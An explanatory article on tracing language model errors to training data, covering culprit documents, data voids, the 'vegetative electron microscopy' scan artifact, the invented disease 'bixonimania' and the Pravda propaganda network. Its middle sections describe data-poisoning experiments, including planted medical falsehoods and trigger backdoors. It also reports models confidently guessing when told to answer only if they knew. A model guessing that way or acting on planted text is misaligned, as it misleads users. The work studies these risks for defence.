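# Language model errors caused by a misleading document and errors caused by missing data

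## What it means for a training document to cause an error

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text, which it learns to do from an enormous collection of existing writing. Much of what it produces is accurate, but some is false. People who investigate a false statement often start by searching the training text for a possible source, and they occasionally find a document containing the same falsehood. In other cases, no such document exists, and the model made the error because the needed fact was missing from the collection, other facts crowded it out, or the training procedure favoured a confident guess.

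OLMo 2 13B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), wrongly gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its main body of training text stops in December 2022. Ai2 publishes its training data, and its *Going beyond open data* (April 2025) reports that a search of that data found the August 2023 date in examples from a later stage of training. The developers then removed statements about cutoff dates from that stage's data for a larger model, OLMo 2 32B.

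The other answer comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), in which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. DeepSeek has not published its training text, so nobody outside the company can confirm that the true date is missing from it. But a model that had learned a wrong date from a web page would presumably have repeated that date instead of giving three different ones.

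### From training text to an answer

The collection of training text is the corpus. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, the model works through the corpus predicting each token from the ones before it. For a document of $T$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

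$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions, in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula doesn't take into account whether the text is true, so the program adjusts the weights for a false sentence in the same way as for a true one.

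Developers then continue training on smaller and more selective data. For OLMo 2 32B, these later stages are mid-training and then post-training, in which the model learns from example answers, from preferences between answers, and from rewards for answers that a program can check. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report in *OLMoTrace* that the data include about 3.1 billion documents in pretraining, 81 million in mid-training and 1.7 million in post-training, with some 4.6 trillion tokens in total. Ai2 found the August 2023 date in the post-training data, which make up well under a thousandth of the documents for a model of this family. A small set of texts can have a large effect if the model trains on it late and it deals directly with the question being asked.

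Recall means answering from the model's weights alone. Many chatbots can also use retrieval, which means that the system fetches web pages or other documents while answering and the model reads them along with the question. A false page fetched this way can cause an error without ever having been in the training data, so deleting it from that data would not fix the error. Kalai and colleagues also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different wrong title without searching the web, so these were failures of recall. OLMoTrace, the tool behind the August 2023 finding, searches the training data only after the model has finished writing. It displays the documents it finds beside the answer, but unlike retrieval, its search cannot affect what the model writes.

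People commonly call a model's confident falsehoods hallucinations, but researchers disagree about what the term covers. Kalai and colleagues apply it to plausible falsehoods generally. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data or the user's input, so a model that faithfully repeats a false training text is wrong but not hallucinating. That definition includes the birthday error but not the August 2023 cutoff error, so "error" is the safer word for both.

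### Four sources of error

A *culprit document* is a training text that states or suggests a false output the model would not have produced without that text. The post-training examples with the August 2023 date may be culprit documents. Jiacheng Liu, the lead researcher on OLMoTrace, told GeekWire that some documents contain false information and "ended up misleading the model".

*Sparse coverage* means that the needed fact is absent from the corpus or appears too rarely for the model to learn it. Kalai's birthday is probably an example. A single appearance may well be too few. Ai2 describes an experiment in which researchers inserted new facts into the training of Olmo models at intervals. The model's confidence in a fact jumped right after training on it, faded during training on other text, and jumped again when the fact was reintroduced. When the fact was repeated word for word, the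 model memorised it quickly and forgot it quickly. Paraphrasing the fact slowed the forgetting.

With *interference*, a frequent association in the training data overrides a rarer correct one, though every text involved may be true. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) describe a model that completed "Présent is in the following language:" with "English" instead of "French". Among the training passages that their method ranked as most strongly promoting "English" was a website notice, repeated many times, that an entry was available only in English and certain other languages. The notice is unrelated to the word "présent", but it puts "English" where the name of a language belongs, and Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages may strengthen a general tendency to give that answer.

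*Diffuse statistical pressure* is a push toward error that comes from the training objective or the grading and acts on all the data, rather than coming from any particular text. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct birthday and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know". A blind guess earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns, so training a model to do well on such tests trains it to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens on a large scale because most popular benchmarks grade this way. They also show that the pretraining objective alone would lead a model to make errors even if every document in the corpus were true.

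An error can have more than one of these sources, and the birthday error very likely has two. The model lacked the date because of sparse coverage, but its giving a date anyway, three times, after being told to reply only if it knew, has to be explained by what training rewarded. The OLMo error may also have two sources. Text written before the end of 2022 could hardly state the cutoff of a model that Ai2 had not yet built, so even without the misleading examples, the pretraining corpus held no right answer to learn.

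The contents of a corpus also do not establish why a model made an error. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the pretraining data contain the correct fact, an incorrect or out-of-context one, or neither. This is a useful first step, and the paper concludes from it that hallucinations have no single cause. But a model may not have learned its error from the false statement found in the corpus, and when the corpus contains the true statement, the model's failure to produce it still needs explaining.

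Some errors fall outside the four sources. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" instead of one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this mainly to the model, because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, and because DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step and probably had similar training data, counts letters reliably. Searching the corpus for a page that miscounts the letters would not help explain the error.

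### Support and influence

A document can be the source of an output in two senses. It *supports* the output if it states or entails what the output says. It *influences* the output to the extent that the output would change if developers removed the document from training or gave it more weight. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) formalises these as "corroborative" and "contributive" attribution. Support depends only on the two texts, so it holds whichever model wrote the output, even if the document was not in the training data. Influence is specific to a model, because it compares that model with one trained without the document or with more weight on it.

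In measurements, the training text most relevant to a fact or query can differ from the text that most affects the model's output. Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters (weights) for one extra step on a chosen sentence, then measured how much the probability of a given fact rose. Sentences that state the fact raised it by 0.52% on average, while sentences picked by an influence-based method, many of which do not state the fact, raised it by 0.90%. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on the model OLMo-3-7B in *LoRIF*. One method chose training examples by their resemblance to the query, and an AI judge rated its choices as more relevant than those of an older influence-based method (2.83 against 2.49 on a scale of 1 to 5), but they affected the model only about a quarter as much.

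Taking one training step at the end of training only approximates influence, because it adds a text, while the definition also covers removing one. Still, the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on treating a matching document as an explanation. Liu and colleagues also warn against this. A document that OLMoTrace displays shares some wording with the answer, and they say users should not take it as a cause or as supporting evidence. In the August 2023 case, the examples also state the false date, so they do support the answer. They probably influenced it too, given how specific the date is, but a text match cannot establish that. The later cleanup cannot establish it either, because the 32B model differs from the 13B model in more than the deleted examples.

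### The leave-one-out effect

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to train the model again without it. The *leave-one-out effect* of document $i$ is the score of an output under the model trained without that document, minus its score under the model trained on everything:

$$\Delta_i = f(\theta_{\mathcal{D}\setminus i}) - f(\theta_{\mathcal{D}})$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the full training set, $\theta_{\mathcal{D}}$ the weights after training on all of it, $\theta_{\mathcal{D}\setminus i}$ the weights after training without document $i$, and $f$ the score, such as the probability of the false answer. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents the difference in $f$ between the two sets of weights as an idealised form of training data attribution, the family of methods that score training examples by their effect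 on a given output.

Suppose that a full model gives "August 2023" a probability of 0.60, and that a model without one particular example gives it 0.10. The effect is 0.10 − 0.60 = −0.50. The minus sign means that the example had been pushing the false answer up. A positive value would mark a text that had been holding it down, as a statement of the true date might. (Many papers use the loss on the output as their score, and then the signs flip.)

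A negative number alone does not make a document the culprit. If removing the document only lowered the probability from 0.60 to 0.55, the model would still give the false date most of the time. Under one definition from Worledge and colleagues, a document contributes only if removing it would change the claim itself. Suppose a model answers that the moon is 3,475 kilometres across. A document counts as contributing if a model trained without it would answer "at least 3,000 kilometers", but not if that model would answer "3,475,000 meters", which is the same distance in different units.

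Measuring the effect is much harder than defining it. Two training runs on identical data yield different models, because the starting weights and the order of the documents vary at random, and removing one document among many rarely changes the result by more than this noise. The experiments in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) include a small neural network whose outputs looked nearly the same whichever single example the researchers left out. The differences emerged only in averages over a very large number of runs. Li and colleagues also needed many runs to test 50 removals with GPT2-small, a model of 124 million parameters. They trained 50 models on the full training set of only 1,024 sequences and, for each of these, 50 more with one example missing, for a total of 2,550 runs. Removing each document in OLMo 2's corpus once would take more than three billion retrainings.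 Researchers therefore estimate the effect from gradients, which show how small changes in the weights would change the loss.

The formula also assumes that everything except document $i$ stays the same. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) studies training in which the model's behaviour affects the data it learns from next, so removing one example changes the examples that follow.

### What would have prevented the error?

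Removing a single document is often the wrong intervention to consider. If fifty pages repeat a falsehood, removing one leaves forty-nine, so each page may show an effect near zero even though together they produced the error. Repetition also makes estimates less reliable. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that gradient-based methods recover a smaller share of the true sources as more documents repeat a fact. Removing whole groups can reveal effects that single removals hide. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), researchers deleted every document relevant to a sample of trivia questions from C4, a large corpus of web text, and trained a new model on the remaining 70% or so. The new model did much worse than the old one on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but the deletion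 made little difference on questions that had had few, which both models answered badly.

So it is better to ask four questions about an error. Would removing one text have prevented it? Would removing many? Would adding a text? Would changing the training rule, meaning the objective or the way answers are graded? A yes to the first question suggests that a single document caused the error. The other three questions don't match the remaining sources as clearly. An error of interference, for example, might be prevented either by removing many of the texts behind the frequent association or by adding texts that state the rarer fact.

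For the August 2023 answer, removing many examples is more likely to work than removing one, because Ai2 found the date in more than one example. That would remove the false date, but supplying the true one would require adding a text. For the birthday, there is probably nothing to remove. One page with the right date might have helped, but if its effect faded as in Ai2's experiment, it would have had to appear late in training or several times. Changing the grading wouldn't give the model the date, but it could make "I don't know" the best available answer. If a wrong date lost a full point, a blind guess would go from earning 1/365 of a point on average to losing 363/365 of one, while "I don't know" would score zero.

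## "Vegetative electron microscopy": a nonsense phrase traced to bad scans

Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to make images of very small things. "Vegetative electron microscopy" does not exist, but about two dozen scientific papers mention it, and several widely used language models have produced the phrase. Researchers have traced it to a handful of old documents. This makes it one of the clearest candidates for an error that deleting a few texts would have prevented, though nobody has tested this by retraining a model without them.

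### From two columns to two dozen papers

The phrase has been traced to a 1959 article printed in two columns. The word "vegetative", from a passage about the cell wall of bacteria, ends a line in the left column, directly opposite the words "electron microscopy" in the right one. Software that turns a scanned page into text can miss the gap between the columns and read straight across, which joins the two. Retraction Watch (2025), a news site that covers scientific misconduct, reports that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer in Kazakhstan who hunts for fraudulent papers, suggested this origin on PubPeer, a forum for criticising published research. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025), by researchers at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), later described the same fault in scans of two 1950s papers from the journal *Bacteriological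 Reviews*.

The phrase seems to have entered modern papers independently of the bad scans. Two Iranian papers used it in English captions and abstracts in 2017 and 2019. In Farsi, the words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*royashi*) differ by a single dot, so one small mistake before translation can turn the technique's real name into the nonsense phrase. When the publisher MDPI later corrected one of the affected papers, it changed "vegetative electron microscopy" to "scanning electron microscopy", which fits this account.

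A Russian chemist who posts under a pseudonym noticed the phrase in 2022 in a paper about removing ibuprofen from wastewater. The chemist told Magazinov, who found more examples, most of them with authors from Iran. The wastewater paper matched a Farsi advertisement for authorship on the messaging service Telegram, which suggests that it came from a paper mill, a business that sells authorship of ready-made papers. Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the material was cellulose made by bacteria, and later issued a correction. By April 2025, Snoswell and colleagues had counted 22 papers containing the phrase on Google Scholar.

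Magazinov guessed that an AI model had learned the phrase from the 1959 scan and written it into text that other papers then plagiarised. That can't explain the earliest Iranian papers, which appeared before the first model known to produce the phrase, OpenAI's GPT-3, came out in 2020. Models may well have spread it afterwards, since it became more common in the 2020s. But authors could also have repeated the translation error, and paper mills could have recycled their own text. The published evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

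### How the Queensland team traced it

To check whether models had memorised the nonsense phrase, the QUT researchers prompted them with passages from the two 1950s papers, as they explained to Freethink for *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real — it's not*. They then looked at whether each model continued with that phrase or with something sensible.

GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but two older models, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. The error remained in GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both released in 2024. Snoswell and colleagues published a screenshot of the most likely continuations from a version of GPT-3.5. The top 17 all contained the phrase, and the team reported that they were 2.2 times as likely as the next prediction.

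That gave the researchers an approximate date, so they compared what developers had disclosed about their training data. In its GPT-3 paper, OpenAI named Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of web pages that was not in the training data for GPT-2 or BERT. The team concluded that the phrase had most likely reached the models through Common Crawl. According to Freethink, they could reach this conclusion only because OpenAI had named the archive. They do not report finding the phrase in Common Crawl itself. The archive holds millions of gigabytes, and they describe it as too large for most researchers outside big technology companies to work with.

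### How strong the inference is

GPT-3 almost certainly learned the phrase from its training text. Chance is a poor explanation, because a model trained without the phrase would be unlikely to rank it above the many sensible ways to continue a passage about bacteria. It is much less certain which text, or which collection, the phrase came from.

One problem is that GPT-3 is also much larger than GPT-2, with 175 billion parameters against 1.5 billion for the largest GPT-2, and larger models memorise more of their training data. The phrase could have appeared a few times in GPT-2's training data without the model retaining it, much as the Olmo models in Ai2's experiment lost confidence in facts soon after training on them. BERT is an even weaker comparison, because its developers trained it to fill in missing words rather than to continue a text. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on two collections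 of books, whose contents it barely described, so Common Crawl wasn't the only new source.

Being in Common Crawl also doesn't put a page in the training set, because developers filter the archive heavily. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much of one kind of web text gets through. They simulated planting comments on web pages and followed them through a modern processing pipeline:

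$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 71.9% of the planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the filters. The 5.5% can't be applied to the old scans, because OpenAI used different filters for GPT-3 and journal articles differ from comments. But text can be lost in conversion and filtering, so finding a page in the archive would be only part of the proof that GPT-3 was trained on it.

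The test favours the scans over the Iranian papers as the source of the phrase. Its prompts came from the 1950s articles, and a model that had learned the phrase only from the Iranian papers would have been less likely to produce it there. A parallel test with passages from the Iranian papers would have helped, but neither the team's article nor the interview mentions one. If GPT-3 learned the phrase from both, deleting the scans alone might have left the error in place, and neither source would be a culprit document by itself.

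The test also doesn't show that the model would recommend the technique to someone who asked how to photograph a cell. It shows that the model had stored the phrase, because when the prompt is a passage from a badly scanned article, the garbled phrase is the correct continuation of the text as it appeared in the training data.

A direct test would be to remove the phrase from the training data and train the model again. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe how to do this without repeating a whole training run. They start from a saved copy of a partly trained model, find the documents in the next stretch of training data that match the fact they are studying, replace those documents, and rerun training on only that stretch. They tried this on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, using simple facts such as the capital of France.

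Replacing every document that mentioned both halves of a fact ("Paris" and "France") made the models less likely to learn it. But their accuracy was still 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points higher than if they had always given the most common answer. To stop the learning completely, the researchers had to replace every document that mentioned either half, which was between 17.3% and 43.7% of the data. Earlier batches of text and chains of related facts may have contributed to the learning.

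A nonsense phrase should be easier to remove from a model than a fact such as Paris being the capital of France. Many true texts indirectly suggest that fact, but hardly any suggest the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", so deleting the exact string from the training data would probably be enough. Outsiders can't test this on GPT-3 because OpenAI has released neither the training data nor saved copies of the model. They could test it on an open model that produces the phrase.

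### Planting false text on purpose

Researchers have more often run the experiment in the other direction, adding false text and comparing the resulting model with one that never received it. The best-known example is *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, which Daniel Alber, Eric Oermann and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They put AI-written medical falsehoods into the Pile, a popular public collection of training text. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where Oermann works. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) note in *Misinformation Without Triggers* that the study compared these models with matched models that had not received the falsehoods, and that clinical reviewers judged the generated passages without knowing which model had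 written them.

The most popular open benchmarks did not identify the corrupted models. A benchmark score averages over many questions, and few of them are likely to involve the planted claims. In a similar case, Tian and Rizoiu further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions, fell by 4.39 points. The score of an identical model trained on true statements about the same capitals fell by 0.31 points less, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The extra training caused the drop, and the score barely reflected whether the statements were true.

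Other groups have planted falsehoods in pretraining data. For *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which came from planted conversations. Some of these conversations contained false comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas. The researchers used 40 phrasings of each question in training and kept 10 others for testing, so a model could not succeed just by repeating a sentence. The bias was still measurable after post-training, and one 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas was slightly smaller than California and gave made-up areas for both.

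Graf and colleagues tested smaller amounts of planted text and made it less conspicuous. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with planted text making up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the tokens. The text favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and they measured whether a model gave higher probability to sentences that favoured the same company. The planted text shifted the models towards the chosen company. Post-training then weakened this shift, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while the 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%.

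These experiments provide the causal evidence that the microscopy case lacks, because the researchers controlled the training data. But they don't reproduce its scale. GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 3 million. Two scanned articles and two Iranian papers would come to well under 100,000 tokens, unless the data held many copies. But retaining an odd phrase is a much smaller change than giving worse medical advice across many questions. The number of documents may also matter more than their share of the data. Graf and colleagues cite earlier work in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden response to a trigger, regardless of the size of the model or its training set.

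### Can developers remove a "digital fossil"?

Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce until it is nearly impossible to remove. One way this could happen, according to Freethink, is that developers train new models on text written by older ones, which can repeat the error. François Chollet, an AI researcher outside the QUT team, told Freethink that he expects more such problems as training data includes more model-written text.

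"Nearly impossible" seems too strong for this phrase. A developer training a new model could delete every document that contains it. The team objects that this would also delete legitimate discussions of the error, including their own article, but losing a few dozen such pages would do little harm. Their argument works better for unnoticed errors, since developers can only filter out errors they know about. The newest models the team tested date from 2024, so the error's permanence is a prediction that would have to be checked on current models.

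Repairing a model that has learned a falsehood is harder. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, further training on text that left out the affected countries did not remove the false capitals. The number of answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true capitals restored the correct answers but sometimes left other damage. The researchers tested for this with a game in which a fixed rule uses a model's yes-or-no answers about a country's capital to pick one of eight city cards. Models that had learned false capitals in place of the true ones and were then corrected favoured the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but scored 10.8% in the game, slightly worse than picking at random. Models that received the same correction without the earlier falsehoods scored 88.4%. The damage was much smaller when the false statements had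 appeared alongside the true ones instead of replacing them, and those models scored 82.7% after correction.

### Why this phrase was traceable

The QUT researchers could search for a three-word phrase that almost nobody writes on purpose. The name of a made-up disease, such as bixonimania, can be searched for in the same way. Most false claims are harder to trace because a model can repeat the claim while changing the words and numbers that would lead back to the source.

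Tian and Rizoiu demonstrate this with real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers further trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, three times each, and asked each model for 12 summaries, opinions or briefings about the fires. The claim about arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers after training on the false posts, compared with 3 after the corrected posts and 1 after the neutral text. Results varied between the three runs on false posts, with the claim appearing in 5, 2 and 8 answers.

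Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others put the arrests at 133, 18 or 13. Someone who searched the training data for "13 people were arrested for arson" would find nothing and might conclude that the model had made the claim up, although the posts had caused it. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the number and the wording separately. Passages that used the phrase "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 58.3% of responses, even when they gave the correct figure of 24. Passages that gave 183 but described the cases as charges never led to it. Someone searching for the suspicious number would therefore have focused on the number when the wording had caused the false claim.

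The microscopy phrase also had few possible sources when GPT-3 learned it: the scans, the two Iranian papers, and perhaps some copies. The same search for a falsehood that many documents repeat would turn up many possible sources. The phrase is becoming harder to trace too, because a model trained today could have learned it from any of the later papers, from PubPeer, or from news reports explaining that it is nonsense.

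The QUT researchers had models from before and after the point when models began producing the phrase, along with some description of each model's training data. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published comparable descriptions for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, so the researchers could establish that the phrase was present in those models, but not whether it came from the old scans or from the papers that followed.

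## An invented disease and a propaganda network: false pages on thinly covered subjects

"Vegetative electron microscopy" got onto the web by accident, but Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, put "bixonimania" there deliberately in 2024. She invented this eye disease to show students how a claim gets from a web page into a chatbot's answers, and several chatbots soon described it as real. At first, every page about the disease was hers. A subject like this is a data void, one with so few reliable pages that unreliable ones dominate search results. The misleading document and the missing data cause the error together, because the false page supplies an answer and no true page competes with it.

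### An invented eye disease

Osmanovic Thunström began with blog posts and then uploaded two papers to Preprints.org, a site that posts research before peer review. The papers claim blue light gives people pink eyelids. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues, 2024) went online on 26 April, and its abstract says the disease affects roughly 1 in 90,000 people. *Bixonimania* (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) followed on 6 May and reports a clinical trial.

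She filled the papers with warning signs. The second paper describes its participants as "made-up individuals" and credits its funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a villain in *The Simpsons*. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser". Other signs take some knowledge to spot. The "blue" light has wavelengths of 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red, and the participants have skin types such as Q and Z, although the real scale runs from I to VI.

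Neither abstract says that anything is made up, so a system that read only the abstracts would have missed the plainest warnings. The second paper also makes the disease look established by citing invented articles, supposedly from dermatology journals. Three of its nine references are invented articles with "bixonimania" in the title.

On 13 April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were already describing bixonimania as a real condition. On 27 April, Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave its prevalence as one person in 90,000. In 2025, according to Smithsonian magazine, ChatGPT might suggest it to someone who described sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids.

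The chatbots were slower to suggest bixonimania when real conditions also fit the question. When Osmanovic Thunström described symptoms without naming the disease, they first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. No true pages discussed bixonimania, but many discuss irritated eyelids.

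The disease also reached the medical literature when *Cureus*, an online medical journal, published a peer-reviewed paper that cited one of the preprints and presented bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026. Osmanovic Thunström thinks it made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, but she does not describe comparing their answers before and after the paper came out.

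### Retrieved or remembered?

Osmanovic Thunström expected her pages to reach the models through Common Crawl, but the first answers came too soon for that. Developers collect pretraining text months before they release a model. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, came out in July 2024 with a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. Copilot and Gemini gave their answers two days before she submitted the first preprint, when only the blog posts were available. Both could search the web, so retrieval is by far the most likely route.

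The models could also have made up an answer from the question alone, since "What is bixonimania?" implies that the disease exists. That could explain an answer that only called it a rare condition, but not one that mentioned pink eyelids or blue light, because nothing in the name suggests them.

Perplexity's answer is the clearest case of retrieval, because it gave the figure from an abstract that had gone online the day before. The source of ChatGPT's answers in 2025 is less clear. By then the pages had been online long enough to enter training data, but ChatGPT could also search the web, and a search for the symptoms might have found the preprints.

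The simplest test is to switch off web search and ask again. If the model still connects the disease with blue light, it is recalling the claim from its weights. The tester should also ask about a made-up disease that no web page mentions, to see how much the model invents from a name alone. Another test is to compare models whose training data end before and after spring 2024. A third is to remove the false pages and see whether the error persists after the search index updates. A retrieved error should disappear, while one learned in training would remain. This last test no longer works well for bixonimania, because many news reports online now say that the disease is fake.

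### The Pravda network

The same question arises, with much more at stake, for the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that only republish posts from Russian state media, Telegram channels and official websites. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts just over 15 million articles since June 2023, on 88 websites in 47 languages, with around 18,000 more added each day. A French government agency linked the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea that the EU sanctioned in July 2025.

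In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. The test covered 15 of these claims, according to an extract in the AI Incident Database. According to Pulse Z, four of the ten chatbots repeated a story, based on a staged video, that a Ukrainian battalion had burned an effigy of Donald Trump.

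In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, NewsGuard's summary of the report, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) argue that the network publishes to influence chatbots, not human readers. They cite a talk in which John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told Russian officials that spreading Russian narratives "can actually change worldwide AI". The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, had already named the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model), though it wrote more cautiously of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

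### Thirteen prompts

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much lower rates and proposed a different explanation. They wrote 13 prompts based on the network's claims. Five came from NewsGuard's report, five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, and three covered well-known falsehoods that major outlets had debunked. On 22 April 2025, they gave each prompt to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, running it on each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for a total of 416 answers.

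Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) cited a Pravda site, nearly all of them from Copilot, but only four of these used the link to back up a falsehood. Most of the others called the claim unverified or tied it to disinformation, but about a third of them presented the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports".

The 5% and NewsGuard's 33% measure different things because the two teams used different prompts and chatbots. Alyukov and colleagues also say that NewsGuard published neither its full prompts nor its scoring rules, chose obscure prompts to get past safety filters, and counted some answers that had flagged a claim as false.

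Their case for data voids depends on which prompts led to the citations. NewsGuard's prompts, which they class as highly specific, produced 14 citations, and their own narrow prompts produced the other 20. The three broad prompts produced none. If the network had successfully groomed the chatbots, they argue, its sites would have been cited in answers to all kinds of prompts. They think ordinary hallucination is unlikely because the chatbots didn't make up web addresses and several gave the same false answer to the same question.

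Three broad prompts are very few, though. The chatbots rarely changed their answers when asked again, so eight answers to one prompt carry little more information than one. If Copilot cited the network every time it received certain prompts, about four prompts would account for all 34 citations. Suppose those four were a random draw from the 13. The chance that all four would be among the ten narrow ones is

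$$\binom{10}{4} \Big/ \binom{13}{4} = \frac{210}{715} \approx 0.29$$

The paper reports a statistically significant link between narrow prompts and citations (p < .05), but this rough calculation suggests that so few prompts could easily produce the pattern by chance.

The source of most of the errors is also unclear from the citations. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5% of its answers, which works out to 14 of the 21 false answers, but Copilot was the one that cited Pravda. Seventeen of the 21 did not use a Pravda link as support. They could have come from another website or the model's weights, or the model could have made them up. A Pravda page is also possible, since chatbots don't always cite the pages they retrieve.

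Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary and acknowledge most of its limits, including the small sample and the narrow set of claims. They did not directly test hallucination or other explanations, and they say they can't entirely rule out that a campaign targets data voids. They doubt that Pravda does so, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

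### Filling the void on purpose

A few months before Alyukov and colleagues reported this pattern, NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi described it in *AI and Data Voids* (2025) and argued that the manipulation works by exploiting data voids. When NewsGuard asked chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, which the world's press had covered heavily, all except DeepSeek correctly called it a Russian atrocity. But several repeated a story that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025. Denmark's military says no such instructor exists.

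Before the strike, according to Sadeghi, the name Jepp Hansen was associated only with an obscure 19th-century immigrant to the United States. Newspapers had no reason to write about Jepp Hansen until the lie was already circulating. Whoever chose the name therefore created both a subject with no reliable coverage and the false pages about it, much as Osmanovic Thunström did when she coined "bixonimania".

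So the clustering on narrow claims is consistent with both explanations. Publishing false pages in bulk would have the most effect where true pages are scarce, even if the people behind it were targeting every subject. The false pages are there because someone seeded them, and they succeed where there are data voids. There is good evidence that data voids matter, but weaker evidence that the Pravda network was designed to exploit them.

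Leaked files show that another Kremlin-linked contractor, the Social Design Agency, had plans of this kind. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on 73 documents, which include a proposal for about 200,000 German web pages and for "training" six AI platforms. The proposal shows what the agency wanted to do, but it is not evidence that chatbots were affected.

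The errors also probably don't depend on Pravda's own pages. In May 2025, NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda sites but still repeated Russian falsehoods, now citing other propaganda sites. Because the network copies its articles, the same claim usually exists elsewhere, and removing the whole network might not change the answer.

### Later audits

Later audits found few links to the Pravda network. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, asked four chatbots questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources, but the whole set contained only two Pravda links (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). In 2026, the German broadcaster NDR found that chatbots cited the network in 2 of 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv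 jako potrava pro chatboty*.

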